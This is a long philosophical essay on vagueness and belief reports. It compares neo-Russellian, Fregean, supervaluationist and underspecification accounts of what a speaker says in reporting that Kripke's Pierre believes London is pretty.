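In his 2017 paper, Schiffer argues on similar grounds that speakers hardly ever mean propositions. In his example, Tom is in a park when a woman comes by calling for Billy, and he tells her, "A boy was here a little while ago." "Boy", "here" and "a little while ago" are all vague, so it is unclear which proposition he meant.

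Schiffer first considers "here". If Tom meant a perfectly precise proposition, he must have referred to an area with exact boundaries. But he had no such area in mind and saw no need for one. He also knew that the woman could not have told which of countless areas he was referring to. Most importantly, he had no way of thinking of one of these areas that would distinguish it from imperceptibly different ones.

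"Boy" may seem easier, since it might simply stand for the property of being a boy. Perhaps this property has an exact limit that nobody can know, such as an age of 531,066,240,000 milliseconds (a little under seventeen years). Schiffer replies that the word's limits change from one use to the next. People may say that Mary is marrying "a boy from Boston" when he is twenty-seven. But if a department has seven male professors, one twenty-seven and the rest over forty, it would be a misuse of the word to say that six men and one boy are professors there.

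Schiffer argues that even if the world contains areas whose boundaries are themselves blurred, Tom did not refer to one, because there would be countless such areas, differing from one another just as finely, and Tom could not single out one of them either. Schiffer also denies that there are many propositions such that it is indefinite whether Tom meant them, because he takes his arguments to show, for each of them, that Tom definitely did *not* mean it. He concludes that there is no proposition that Tom meant. Since nearly every utterance is vague, the same is true of nearly everything anyone says.

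Schiffer accepts that Tom told the woman something true. Tom's remark is clearly true if a five-year-old boy was within three metres of him eight minutes earlier, and clearly false if a ninety-year-old woman was the only person within a kilometre in the previous two hours. Schiffer also thinks the sentence "Tom knew that a boy had been nearby" is true. He denies only that the words after "that" refer to a proposition.

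His weakest step is rejecting the remaining possibility, that Tom's intention was itself unsettled between many areas. For each area, it would then be indefinite whether Tom referred to it, rather than definite that he did not. Others hold that a speaker like Tom puts forward several propositions at once. If either account is right, a speaker can mean something without having a specific intention, and this applies to Pierre's neighbour as much as to Tom.

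If Schiffer is right, however, the meaning-intention problem is no longer a special objection to the hidden-indexical theory. "London" and "pretty" are both vague, so by his reasoning there is no proposition for Pierre to believe, let alone a type of way of thinking under which he believes it. Every theory that treats belief as a relation to a proposition then has this problem, even if it doesn't mention ways of thinking, so the lack of specificity is no reason to prefer one of these theories to another.

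But vagueness doesn't account for everything that can go wrong in a belief report. The candidates for what Tom meant differ only about borderline cases, such as a boy at the far edge of the lawn, so the woman can act on his remark without knowing where "here" ends. When a speaker has no part of Pierre's story in mind, the candidates for what she meant differ about Pierre's actual situation, even if nothing in it is borderline. If she reports that he believes that London is pretty, a listener couldn't tell from this whether he would enjoy a walk around his own neighbourhood.

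## Theories on which the report has one content without any selection

The speaker who reports that Pierre believes that London is pretty, with no part of his story in mind, faces a problem only if she or the conversation has to supply a way of thinking. Nathan Salmón, Scott Soames and David Braun deny that either must. They hold that she claims only that Pierre believes the proposition in some way or other. They are called neo-Russellians after Bertrand Russell, who insisted to Frege that Mont Blanc itself is part of what we assert when we say how high it is. Followers of Frege hold that the words after "believes that" already refer to a way of thinking, so the speaker doesn't need to add one.

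### Believing in some way or other

Salmón calls a way of taking a proposition a guise. In *À Propos de Pierre, Does He . . . or Doesn't He?* (2023), Salmón analyses belief like this:

B(x, p) ⇔ ∃g [ x grasps p by means of g ∧ BEL(x, p, g) ]

Here x is the believer, p is the proposition and g is a guise. BEL(x, p, g) means that x inwardly assents to p when taking it in the way g.

Nothing in this formula depends on the context. Crimmins's 1992 formula had a place for a condition on the believer's representations, which could be strict or empty. Salmón's formula works as if that condition were always empty. The report is therefore unspecific, like "There is a dog in the garden", and is true if Pierre assents under at least one guise. The speaker has made one definite claim, which is true because of the belief Pierre acquired in France.

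Strictly speaking, guises are not part of what the speaker said. *Illogical Belief* (Salmón 1989) claims that the two sides of the formula are necessarily equivalent, but not that they mean the same. "Believes" stands for a relation between a person and a proposition, and the formula explains what it takes to stand in that relation. Schiffer's meaning-intention problem therefore doesn't arise for the literal content of the report, since the speaker doesn't have to mean anything about guises.

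Salmón says little about what guises are. By definition, a fully rational person who takes conflicting attitudes to one proposition must take it under different guises. A guise need not determine what the thought is about, because two people whose brains matched molecule for molecule could take different objects in the same way. We can often identify a guise by a sentence. Let f(Lois, "Clark flies") be the way Lois would take the proposition if someone put it to her in those words.

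### Denials

A claim that is easy to make true is hard to deny. "There is no dog in the garden" rules out every breed, and "Lois does not believe that Clark flies" rules out every guise:

¬∃g [ Lois grasps p by means of g ∧ BEL(Lois, p, g) ]

Lois assents to the proposition p under the guise f(Lois, "Superman flies"). Given direct reference, p is also the proposition that Clark flies, so it is false that Lois does not believe that Clark flies. Salmón accepts this result and others like it. On his view, Lois believes that Clark is Superman, because she assents to that proposition when someone puts it to her as "Superman is Superman", and she also believes that Superman is not Superman.

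What is true of Lois, according to Salmón, is that she *withholds* belief:

WB(x, p) ⇔ ∃g [ x grasps p by means of g ∧ ¬BEL(x, p, g) ]

The negation now comes after "there is a guise", so a person can both believe a proposition and withhold belief from it. Salmón applies the same idea to a version of Kripke's case in which Pierre still says "Londres est jolie" but, when asked in English, says he has no opinion about London. Pierre then suspends judgement, which for Salmón requires a guise under which he does not assent to the proposition or, taken in the corresponding way, to its negation. Pierre can meet this condition while believing, under his French guise, that London is pretty, so failing to assent to a sentence doesn't show that one lacks the belief. In *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, Salmón therefore keeps the principle that assent implies belief and rejects its converse,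 which he thinks Kripke's own example refutes.

Sean Crawford tried to avoid guises here by proposing that to withhold belief in p is to believe that one does not believe p. Salmón replies with the case of a man who sees his own reflection in a mirror and takes it for a stranger. If he thinks that the stranger doesn't believe p, he believes of himself that he doesn't believe p, although he may have no doubts about p. To exclude this case, Crawford would have to require that the person think of himself *as himself*, which is a guise. So guises are hard to avoid in describing the believer, even if they aren't part of what a reporter says about him.

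### Why the denials seem true

Nearly everyone who knows the story would say that Lois doesn't believe that Clark flies, and neo-Russellians have to explain why. Most of them start with the difference between what a speaker says and what she conveys. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "John is sober today" may be true of a man who never drinks, but it misleadingly suggests that he sometimes drinks.

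Salmón thinks that several things mislead us about Lois. We may confuse the proposition that Clark is Superman with the claim that the English sentence "Clark is Superman" is true, which Lois certainly doesn't accept. We may also infer from her refusal to assent that she doesn't believe the proposition at all, when she only withholds belief from it. And when someone has mistaken one thing for two, speakers have an established practice of choosing their words to convey how she takes the proposition. "Lois believes that Clark flies" then conveys:

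BEL(Lois, p, f(Lois, "Clark flies"))

This is false, and we mistake it for what the report says.

Schiffer objected that speakers who convey something true by saying something false, as in irony, normally know they are doing so. But people who deny that Lois believes that Clark flies think they are speaking the literal truth. Salmón answers that speakers can also use a sentence to convey something stronger than its meaning and mistake the stronger claim for the meaning. For example, "Jane became pregnant and she got married" suggests that the pregnancy came first. Some people would call the sentence false if the wedding came first, although "and" doesn't strictly specify the order.

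The comparison helps but is imperfect. Most people will accept the sentence about Jane once the speaker adds "though not in that order", but few will accept that Lois knew all along that Clark was Superman, whatever the speaker adds. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a related difficulty. On Grice's theory, hearers must be able to work out what a speaker suggests partly from what she literally says, but it is doubtful that ordinary speakers have ever realised, at any level, that the two reports about Lois have the same literal content.

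Salmón also gives a positive argument. Suppose that Floyd claims that Superman is mild-mannered, and that Lois believes anything Floyd says about Superman. It follows that Lois believes that Superman is mild-mannered. The premises specify which propositions she believes but not how she takes them, so the conclusion can't specify that either. This is a good argument that *some* reports leave open how the believer thinks of the matter. But Crimmins could agree, because his condition may be empty, and it would naturally be empty in a conversation about Lois's trust in Floyd. The argument doesn't show that the condition is empty when people are discussing why Lois ignores Clark.

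Braun agrees that the two reports about Lois say the same thing, but he doubts that ordinary speakers are sophisticated enough to convey information about guises. On his account, the hearer takes the proposition that the whole report expresses in one way when she hears "Superman" and in another when she hears "Clark". She can therefore rationally accept one report and reject the other, much as Lois does with the sentences about flying.

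An objection of Schiffer's seems to apply here too. Floyd knows that Clark is Superman, but still believes that Lois believes that Superman flies and that she doesn't believe Clark flies. For the neo-Russellian, Floyd therefore believes a proposition and its negation. We could excuse Lois because she takes her two ways of thinking to be of two different men, but Floyd has no such excuse. Salmón accepts that Floyd has these beliefs and is reasonable. He argues that the objection depends on a principle that fails in such cases, namely that a rational person who sees that one thing he believes trivially implies another will either believe the second or give up the first. In his view, Kripke's complaint that Pierre cannot draw simple conclusions from his beliefs depends on the same principle.

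Reports also have to help us explain and predict what people do. Suppose that Superman's enemy Lex believes that he should hide if Superman is nearby. He sees Clark, so according to the neo-Russellian he believes that Superman is nearby, yet he doesn't hide. Braun's answer, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is that we should expect someone who believes a conditional and its antecedent to draw the conclusion only if he takes the antecedent in matching ways both times, and Lex does not. This is a sensible account of Lex, but it means that a hearer who knew only the literal content of the two reports could not predict what he would do. She would also need to know the guises under which he believes that content.

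The neo-Russellian therefore gives the report a definite content by leaving out much of what hearers want from it. If speakers *convey* a guise, as Salmón holds, we can ask again which one. His function f picks out a guise when the believer would take the proposition in exactly one way on hearing the reporter's sentence. It picks out none in the case of Peter and Paderewski, where Peter associates the same sentence with two guises. But on Salmón's view, any remaining indeterminacy affects only what the speaker conveys, and her report is still definitely true.

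### Names that seem to matter without "believes"

Jennifer Saul's sentences about Superman and Clark Kent, of which the one about the phone booth has already come up, offer the neo-Russellian some support. As Pitt notes in *A Return to Simple Sentences*, they contain none of the constructions that philosophers usually blame when swapping names makes a difference. Here is another pair:

Superman leaps more tall buildings than Clark Kent.

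Superman leaps more tall buildings than Superman.

People tend to judge the first sentence true and the second false, even when they know that Superman is Clark Kent. But one man can't leap more buildings than himself, so both sentences seem to be false. If our judgements about names can go wrong here, perhaps our judgements about what Lois believes go wrong too.

Braun and Saul (2002), in *Simple sentences, substitutions, and mistaken evaluations*, argue that the two sentences cannot differ in truth value, and that people hear a difference because they make a mistake in evaluating the sentences, not because of anything the sentences suggest. We keep information under the name "Superman" in one mental file and information under "Clark Kent" in another. To judge the first sentence, we compare the files, and doing so distracts us from the fact that both files are about the same man. Braun and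 Saul liken this mistake to one people make when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took into the Ark. Most answer "two", although they know it was Noah's Ark.

Graeme Forbes defends the ordinary judgement. He thinks the first sentence can mean that Superman, so personified, leaps more tall buildings than Clark, so personified. The word "so" refers to the name, as it does in Quine's sentence about Giorgione, so swapping the names changes the claim. Forbes points out that writers write such sentences while thinking about the identity. For example, the historian Orlando Figes wrote of Shostakovich's ties to the traditions of St Petersburg "even if he was forced to live in Leningrad". Figes knew that these are one city, and his remark depends on readers knowing it too.

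This counts strongly against distraction as a *general* explanation. Saul's sentences still show that the choice of name can matter without a verb like "believe", so any theory that explains the difference by the verb alone is incomplete. But they give us little reason to dismiss our judgements about Lois. Those judgements help us predict that she will ask Superman, not Clark, for a rescue, while our choice of name for the man who leaps buildings doesn't help us predict anything similar.

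### Limiting the guises does not rescue the denials

A neo-Russellian might try to make more denials true by counting only the ways of thinking that matter in the conversation. In the version best known in linguistics, which Percus and Sauerland published in 2003, the context supplies functions that take a thing to a description of it. A report is true if at least one of these descriptions fits what the believer thinks. So "Plato did not believe that Phosphorus was visible in the evening" can be true when the only relevant descriptions are of the planet as seen in the morning.

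Lederman (2021), in *Fine-grained semantics for attitude reports*, shows that this fails for "Plato did not believe that Hesperus is Phosphorus". According to the theory, Plato did believe it if:

∃G₁ ∃G₂ [ G₁ and G₂ are salient for Plato ∧ in every world w compatible with what he believes, G₁(Hesperus)(w) = G₂(Phosphorus)(w) ]

Let G₁ and G₂ be the same function, G. Hesperus is Phosphorus, so G yields the same description for both, and the equation holds in every world. The denial can therefore be true only if no such function is salient for Plato. But in such a context it would also be true that Plato did not believe that Athens was a city. Goodman and Lederman recognised that elementary generation faces much the same problem with Lois.

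Lederman is open to the possibility that such denials have no true reading. In this paper, though, he assumes that they have one, and develops a theory on which "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" contribute different things to the sentence. That is also the basic idea of Frege's theory.

### Words that refer to ways of thinking

Frege held that a word has both a reference and a sense, which is a way of thinking of the reference. He also held that a sentence refers to its truth value, and that the references of its parts determine the reference of the whole. "Superman flies" and "Clark flies" have the same truth value, so if "believes" operated on truth values, Lois would have to believe both or neither. Frege's solution was that words after "believes that" refer instead to their ordinary senses, and the sentence they form refers to the proposition it ordinarily expresses. "Lois believes that Superman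 flies" and "Lois believes that Clark flies" therefore relate Lois to different propositions.

The denials are now straightforwardly true, since Lois does not believe that Clark flies or that Clark is Superman. A speaker selects a way of thinking just by choosing the word.

This works only if names have senses, and Kripke gave reasons to doubt that they do. Suppose the sense of "Aristotle" is "the pupil of Plato who tutored Alexander and wrote the *Nicomachean Ethics*". Someone claims to have found documents proving that Aristotle lied about being Plato's pupil and Alexander's tutor, and stole the book. If the description fixed whom the name refers to, the story could not be true, because if it were, the name would refer to nobody. But historians would understand the story and argue about whether the documents proved it.

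Fregeans have suggested other senses that avoid this problem. Forbes proposes that the sense of a name is "the subject of this dossier", where the dossier is the mental file that a person has labelled with the name. David Chalmers suggests something like "the one whom the people I got this name from use it to refer to". Both senses vary from person to person, since they mention *this* dossier or the people *I* got the name from. So if the name in a report refers to its sense, we need to know which person's sense it refers to.

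### Whose way of thinking?

Suppose Ann tells Ben, "You believe that I am hungry." Frege thought that each person is presented to himself in a way in which he is presented to no one else. If "I" refers to Ann's own way of thinking of herself, Ben cannot have the belief she ascribes to him. Frege allowed that, in talking to others, we must use "I" in a sense they can grasp, such as "he who is speaking to you at this moment". But Ben may have formed his belief before Ann spoke, by watching her stare at a menu. If "I" instead refers to Ben's way of thinking of Ann, its ordinary sense doesn't determine what it refers to here, and Ben may have several ways of thinking of her.

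A Fregean can reply that Ann's report is *de re*. It means that she is someone whom Ben believes to be hungry, and it leaves open how he thinks of her. This is plausible, but it gives up the claim that the speaker's word "I" selects a way of thinking. It also doesn't explain what Ann and Ben have in common when she says "I am hungry" and he believes her. He seems to believe what she said, but on Frege's theory the proposition he believes differs from the one she expressed.

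The same question arises with shared names, most sharply in the case of Peter, who doesn't realise that Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the Polish prime minister are the same man. Does Peter believe that Paderewski has musical talent?

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a Fregean can decline to answer the question about Peter as it stands. Peter has two names that sound alike, just as we have one "Socrates" for the philosopher and another for the Brazilian footballer. If someone asked us whether Socrates was a chain-smoker, we would ask which Socrates they meant. Similarly, we may ask whether the question about Peter concerns Paderewski the pianist or Paderewski the statesman. On Forbes's theory, a report is about the single way of thinking, among the believer's, that corresponds to the reporter's sentence, but Peter has two. If the conversation is about pianists,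 only one of them is relevant and the report is in order. If nothing in the context favours either, it is indeterminate which belief the speaker is ascribing. In this case, the Fregean needs context to select a way of thinking, just as Crimmins and Perry do.

Kit Fine thinks that we can accept the report that Peter believes that Paderewski has musical talent, and also the report that Peter believes that Paderewski has none, as long as we make them separately. Neither report requires us to choose whether Peter is thinking of Paderewski as a pianist or as a statesman. Fine thinks we should not join the reports with "and", because the speaker would then be using the name twice in a coordinated way, as plainly standing for one person, and Peter's two beliefs are not coordinated like that. A drawback of this view is that we can accept two reports but not their conjunction.

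### Ways of thinking that match well enough

A Fregean can also deny that the believer's way of thinking must be exactly the one the reporter's words express. The two might only need to match well enough. Chalmers develops this idea in *The Components of Content*.

Chalmers divides the content of a belief into two parts. Its *subjunctive* content concerns how things might have been, and what a name contributes to it normally depends only on the name's bearer. Its *epistemic* content concerns the ways the world could turn out to be, for all one can know by reasoning alone. Suppose you see Chalmers's trousers catch fire. You and he both believe that his trousers are on fire, and your beliefs have the same subjunctive content, but he jumps into a river and you stay where you are. He thinks of the man on fire as himself and you do not, and Chalmers explains the difference in behavior by this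 difference in epistemic content.

A report, in his account, concerns both parts. In the notation used earlier for beliefs, where B(x, b) means that b is one of x's beliefs, its condition for truth is roughly:

"x believes that S" is true ⇔ ∃b [ B(x, b) ∧ b has the subjunctive content of S ∧ the epistemic content of b is S-appropriate ]

The report "Ralph believes that Clark Kent is muscular" is true if Ralph thinks of him as whoever is called "Clark Kent", or as the reporter with glasses at the *Daily Planet*, but false if Ralph thinks of him only as the man in the cape. On its most natural reading, "Tom believes that he is hungry" requires Tom to think of himself as himself. If Tom sees a man clutching his belly and thinks that man is hungry, without realising that he is looking in a mirror, the report is false on that reading.

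This deals well with Ann and Ben, because Ben needs only an appropriate way of thinking of Ann, not necessarily her own. It also allows one report to cover many people who think of the same man in different ways. And since a report requires only *some* belief with appropriate content, it can be unspecific and still require more than it does on Salmón's theory, so it can still be false that Lois believes that Clark flies.

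The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that a Fregean's standard for an appropriate way of thinking must require less than sameness of sense but more than sameness of reference. If the standard is too strict, Ben's belief won't count, and if it is too loose, Lois will count as believing that Clark flies. Chalmers suggests, as rules of thumb, that a way of thinking will often be appropriate if it is not too different from the reporter's own, or if it involves the words that she uses. He admits that these don't amount to a general condition, that the standard is somewhat vague and may depend on context, and that its precise nature is one of the hardest questions about belief reports.

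Both of Peter's ways of thinking involve the name "Paderewski", so both are appropriate by the second rule, and it is true that he believes that Paderewski has musical talent. Chalmers says the same about Pierre and "London". But suppose two diplomats are wondering whether to invite the prime minister to play at a reception, and one says that Peter believes that Paderewski has musical talent. The other would take this as a report of Peter's opinion of the politician, and would be badly misled. If the report is nevertheless true, Chalmers needs something like Salmón's distinction between what the diplomat said and what he conveyed. If it is false, the conversation has set a stricter standard than the rule does.

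Suppose that Pierre believes London is pretty only because of the photograph of it that he once saw without a caption. His way of thinking of the city doesn't involve the name "London", and whether it is "not too different" from the reporter's depends on what we compare. The two may be close if she knows London by its skyline, but not if she knows it as the capital of England. One reasonable standard makes the report true and another makes it false, and the speaker's words don't determine which standard to use.

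## What is said when nothing selects a way of thinking

Someone who knows Pierre's whole story says, with no part of it in mind, that he believes that London is pretty. Philosophers have at least four accounts of such a remark, developed mostly for sentences that have nothing to do with belief. On the first, the speaker expressed no proposition. On the second, she claimed only that Pierre believes it in some way or other. On the third, her remark is true only if every reasonable way of completing it would make it true. On the fourth, she put forward several propositions at once.

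### Remarks that succeed without a single content

Many remarks work well even though they have no single content. Buchanan (2024), in *Underspecification and Communication*, describes two students, Chet and Tim, getting ready for a party. Chet tells Tim, "Every beer is in the bucket." He could mean every beer they bought at the shop, every beer they will serve or every beer in the apartment, and he could identify the bucket as the one in the backyard or the one full of ice. These are different propositions. If a previous tenant had left a bottle in the fridge, it would be false that every beer in the apartment is in the bucket, but it could still be true that every beer they bought is.

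Buchanan argues that Chet didn't assert any one of these propositions. Chet couldn't reasonably expect Tim to arrive at any particular one, and Tim doesn't have to grasp any particular one to understand him. Tim still learns where the beer is. In Buchanan's view, Chet's remark comes with a "cloud" of propositions, and we should stop looking for a single thing he asserted.

Jeffrey King calls this felicitous underspecification. In *Précis of felicitous underspecification* (King 2024), he recalls surfing with a friend, Glenn, while some surfers nearby were getting incredible rides. King said, "Those guys are good." The surfers stretched along the beach, and nothing determined exactly which of them he was talking about, but Glenn found nothing wrong with the remark. King contrasts this with saying "He is smart" when no man is in view, under discussion or on the speaker's mind. That remark is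 defective, and a hearer could only respond by asking who "he" is.

The report about Pierre could be like either of these. On King's theory, as Buchanan's 2024 review of *Felicitous Underspecification* explains it, an expression has a range of candidates only if the speaker intends that range and an attentive hearer could recognise this. The speaker intends to exclude everything outside the range and is indifferent between the candidates inside it. If the person talking about Pierre has given no thought to how he thinks of London, she may not have intended any range, and her hearers may have to ask what she means, as they would with "He is smart". If she is instead aware of both notions and doesn't care which her hearers consider, her report would have a range of candidates, as King's remark about the surfers did.

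The two cases still differ. Any reasonable choice of surfers would have directed Glenn's attention to much the same people and presumably would have made King's remark true. The report about Pierre, however, is true on some candidate readings and false on others.

### Three ways to complete the report

Suppose that the report concerns a set of Pierre's notions, N, and that nothing determines which set it is. Following the constraint formula of Crimmins and Perry, we can say:

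"Pierre believes that S" is true relative to N ⇔ ∃n [ n ∈ N ∧ Pierre has a belief that involves n and has the content that S ]

N could contain only the notion he formed in France, only the one he formed in London, or both. The table shows what each option implies for the report, its denial, and the report that he has the opposite belief.

| Report | "Londres" notion alone | "London" notion alone | Both notions |
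|---|---|---|---|
| Pierre believes that London is pretty. | true | false | true |
| Pierre does not believe that London is pretty. | false | true | false |
| Pierre believes that London is not pretty. | false | true | true |

The denial is true exactly when the positive report is false. The report that he believes that London is *not* pretty differs from the denial because it requires a further belief, which he has under his "London" notion. If both notions count, he believes that London is pretty and also believes that it is not.

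**No proposition.** In *Vague, So Untrue* (2007), Braun and Sider defend a view they call semantic nihilism and trace to Frege. It holds that we must eliminate vagueness from a sentence before we can apply ideas such as truth and implication to it. If we extend this view from vague words to missing notions, none of the three reports about Pierre is true or false until somebody chooses a column of the table. Since nearly every sentence is vague, a nihilist has to say that people hardly ever say anything true. She can reply that we can still treat a sentence as true for practical purposes if it would be true however we removed the vagueness. But none of the three reports is true in every column, so this reply doesn't allow us to treat any of them as true.

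**Some way or other.** If the report defaults to "in some way or other", the column for both notions applies, since these are Pierre's only notions of London. The positive report is true, its denial is false, and it is true that he believes that London is not pretty. Salmón's formula gives the same verdicts, but here the speaker claims only "in some way or other" when nothing more specific is available. This default is cautious for a positive report, because a report that is true on any choice of notions is also true when all of them count. A hearer who concludes only that the person believes it in some way or other therefore takes the smallest risk.

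Supervaluation is a technique for dealing with vague language. García-Carpintero explains in *Supervaluationism and the Report of Vague Contents* that a vague sentence can be made precise in various ways that respect its meaning. The sentence is determinately true if it is true on all of them, determinately false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. García-Carpintero is concerned with vague words, but we can also treat the columns of the table as ways of making a report precise. Each of the three reports is true in at least one column and false in at least one, so none is determinately true or determinately false.

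Unlike nihilism, supervaluation still makes some statements about Pierre true. It is true in every column that either he believes that London is pretty or he doesn't. It is also true in every column that either he believes that London is pretty or he believes that London is not pretty. The second statement is informative, since it would be false of someone with no opinion of London.

Buchanan objects that the speaker definitely did not intend to communicate any particular candidate, so it isn't indeterminate which one she asserted. Schiffer made much the same objection about Tom and the boy in the park. But a supervaluationist doesn't have to say that the speaker asserted one of the candidates. García-Carpintero accepts that there are vague contents and uses the precise ones only to determine whether what someone said is true. So she may have asserted one incomplete content, which is determinately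 true only if every way of completing it would be true.

Hodgson (2018), in *Meaning underdetermines what is said, therefore utterances express many propositions*, agrees with Buchanan that no single candidate is what Chet meant, but concludes that Chet meant all of them. On this account, Tim understands Chet if he entertains at least one. Chet has a general intention that any of the candidates would satisfy, and so he has a derivative state towards each, which Hodgson calls an intention\*. As a rough test, a speaker has an intention\* towards a proposition if he would be happy for his hearer to take him to mean it. Unlike an ordinary intention, an intention\* does not fail if the hearer thinks of a different candidate. *Underdetermination, domain restriction, and theory choice* defends the related idea that two interpretations of a speaker may be compatible even if they assign different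 propositions to her remark.

Hodgson applies this to belief reports. Someone who says that Chet believes that every beer is in the bucket says that he believes the first candidate proposition, that he believes the second, and so on, rather than that he believes a set of propositions. The candidates here come from the words "every beer is in the bucket". Given direct reference, "London is pretty" supplies just one proposition, so a defender of that view would have to hold that the speaker says several things because of the missing notion. A follower of Frege could use Hodgson's account as it stands, because each of Pierre's ways of thinking of London would yield a different proposition for him to believe.

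The speaker who reports that Pierre believes that London is pretty therefore says three things, two of them true and one false. If she instead denies that he believes this, she says one true thing and two false things. Hodgson holds that we can assess each proposition for truth separately, but this doesn't tell us whether the remark as a whole is true. We could add a rule that a remark is true if at least one of its propositions is true, but then the report and its denial would both be true. If we required all of the propositions to be true, neither the report nor its denial would be true.

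On King's own theory, hearers should accept the weakest claim that helps to answer the question they are discussing and is compatible with what they already know, unless a stronger one would answer the question better. Depending on the conversation, this may be the conjunction of the candidates or their disjunction, or it may not matter which candidate they accept. The rule works well for surfers but badly for Pierre. Hearers who know his story know that the conjunction is false, and they learn nothing new from the disjunction. Hearers who know only that he has two notions of London, and who wonder what he thinks of the city under each, would get the fullest answer from the conjunction, so if they followed the rule they would accept something false.

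Buchanan objects more generally that being the best answer to the question under discussion can't make a claim what the speaker intended to communicate. And if there are fifteen candidates, it is hard to see why she would mean the conjunction of all fifteen rather than of the first twelve. According to Buchanan, King is sympathetic to the reply that competent speakers have internalised the rule and are guided by it. The worry about fifteen candidates is also less serious here, because Pierre has only two notions of London and a speaker could easily intend "one or the other".

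### When every choice gives the same answer

In a variant of the case, Pierre moves to a handsome part of London and begins to say "London is pretty" in English. He still thinks that Londres is a different city and that it is pretty. Someone who knows all this says, again with neither notion in mind, that Pierre believes that London is pretty.

Her report is true whether it concerns his "Londres" notion, his "London" notion, or both. On each of these choices, "He doesn't believe that London is pretty" and "He believes that London is not pretty" are both false. The report is therefore true by default, and it is determinately true according to supervaluation. On the several-propositions account, everything the speaker said is true. Only nihilism implies that her report is not true, and even a nihilist can say that treating it as true does no harm in this case.

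The report's content is still indeterminate, because nothing has settled which notions it concerns. The candidate contents differ, because in other circumstances they would have different truth values. If Pierre had never heard the stories about Londres, a report about his "Londres" notion alone would be false, but one about his "London" notion would be true. In the actual circumstances all the candidates have the same truth value, so the report has a determinate truth value.

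*Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* gives an example from the history of physics. Before Newton, people did not distinguish between mass and weight, and nothing in their use of "heavier than" settled which of the two they were comparing. If an object on the moon has more mass but less weight than an object on the earth, there is no fact about whether it is "heavier" in their sense. But if one object has both more mass and more weight than another, it is determinately heavier. Almost everything these people compared was on the surface of the earth, where mass and weight go together, so the indeterminacy hardly ever affected whether what they said was true.

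Crimmins and Perry relied on the same kind of agreement when they admitted that some reports fall between their two formulas. Most people have connected their different ways of thinking of most cities, so reports of their opinions usually have the same truth value whichever way we choose. Pierre is unusual because his opinions differ between his two notions.

### Denials

"In some way or other" is a much less attractive default for denials, because a denial then rules out every way of believing, as it does on Salmón's theory. Similarly, if someone says "It isn't raining" with no particular place in mind, nobody would take her to mean that it isn't raining anywhere on earth.

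A defender of the default could say instead that someone who denies that Pierre believes that London is pretty means only that there is some way in which he does not believe it. But then the denial no longer contradicts the positive report, since both are true. A better reply is that people rarely deny that someone has a belief without some cue that selects a notion, such as the name "Clark" in a denial about Lois. The default applies only when there are no such cues, so it avoids most of the implausible verdicts that Salmón has to accept.

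If the original report expressed no proposition, a denial has nothing to contradict. Crimmins and Perry's solution for the blind man is that the speaker denies that any notion of the relevant kind figures in such a belief. This doesn't help when there are too many notions instead of too few. Suppose the relevant kind is "the one notion of London that we are discussing". No notion fits that description, so it would be true both that Pierre doesn't believe that London is pretty and that he doesn't believe that London is not pretty. Together, these denials would wrongly describe Pierre, who has two opinions of London, as having none.

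Supervaluation does better here. The denial is neither determinately true nor determinately false, which would explain why we hesitate to accept or reject it. García-Carpintero distinguishes a sentence's being determinately true from its being true on one way of making it precise. Given this distinction, a hearer who responds "That's not true" can correctly reject the report as not determinately true without claiming that Pierre lacks the belief.

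### Two reporters who disagree

Marta says that Pierre believes that London is pretty, and Hugo says that Pierre does not. Both know all the facts of the case, and neither has a particular notion in mind. They seem to disagree.

If the report defaults to "in some way or other", Marta and Hugo do disagree, and Marta is right. The dispute is then easier to settle than it looks, since Marta could win just by mentioning the stories Pierre heard in France. Hugo would probably reply that he knows about the stories but didn't mean them, although by hypothesis he had nothing particular in mind when he spoke. If instead neither expressed a proposition, they only seem to disagree.

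According to supervaluation, Marta and Hugo contradict each other as long as we make both remarks precise in the same way. In each column of the table, exactly one of them is then right, although neither is determinately right. If we could choose a notion for each remark separately, we could give Marta the "Londres" notion and Hugo the "London" notion, and both would be right. García-Carpintero discusses a requirement that we coordinate how we make different remarks precise. Brian Weatherson and Rosanna Keefe have used this requirement to defend supervaluation. Coordination is reasonable here because Hugo is answering Marta, but it would not be if they were in separate conversations, one about France and one about Pierre's neighbourhood.

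On the several-propositions account, Marta and Hugo have three disagreements, and she is right in two of them. This seems an odd result, but the account has a more serious problem. Hodgson's condition for understanding a speaker is plausible for Chet because Tim will find the beer whichever candidate he thinks of. But suppose two people hear Marta, and one takes her to be talking about the city Pierre has heard of and the other about the city he lives in. Each has entertained one of the propositions she meant, so by this condition both have understood her. Yet the first has learned something true, while the second will wrongly expect Pierre to enjoy a walk near his home. Most people would say that the second hearer misunderstood Marta, though we could say instead that he understood her and she told him something false.

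John MacFarlane's theory of vagueness suggests another way to understand the dispute. MacFarlane holds that vagueness comes from indecision about how to use words. If we both know exactly how tall Richard is and I call him tall, I may be proposing that we count people of his height as tall. To represent such proposals, MacFarlane takes the content of an assertion to be a set of pairs, each consisting of a possible world and a complete plan for what to do, including how to use words. The content of Marta's report would be something like this:

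{ ⟨w, h⟩ : in w, Pierre has a belief that London is pretty involving a notion that counts according to h }

Here w is a possible world and h is a plan. Since Marta and Hugo agree about the facts, they could be disagreeing about which of Pierre's notions should count.

Buchanan replies that MacFarlane's theory faces the same problem as the theories it is supposed to replace. A speaker has usually settled some details of her plan but not others, and a hearer can't work out exactly which. The objection is weaker in Marta and Hugo's case, because they have only two notions to argue about. But the theory fits an argument between them better than it fits Marta's original remark. If she hadn't thought about how to count Pierre's notions, she was hardly proposing a way to do it.

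### Believing the same thing

Pierre has a cousin in France, Claire, who has heard the same stories and believes that London is pretty. If Pierre and Claire both believe that London is pretty, it seems to follow that there is something they both believe.

If both reports default to "in some way or other", Pierre and Claire believe the same proposition, because each has a belief with the content that London is pretty. By the same reasoning, Pierre and his neighbours all believe that London is not pretty. He therefore agrees with both Claire and his neighbours, although she disagrees with them. This is odd, but it seems a fair description of someone in his situation. Crimmins and Perry also count two people as believing the same proposition if their beliefs have the same content, but they do not offer this as an analysis of what people mean when they *say* that two people "believe the same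 thing". That phrase might also tacitly concern the believers' notions, and in a conversation about Pierre's neighbourhood, it would be natural to deny that he and Claire believe the same thing about London.

According to supervaluation, it is indeterminate whether they both believe that London is pretty, because it is indeterminate whether Pierre does. But whichever notions we choose for him, if they both believe it, there is something they both believe, so the inference is valid even though one of its premises is indeterminate. A nihilist can't say this, because she thinks that implication doesn't apply until we have chosen his notions.

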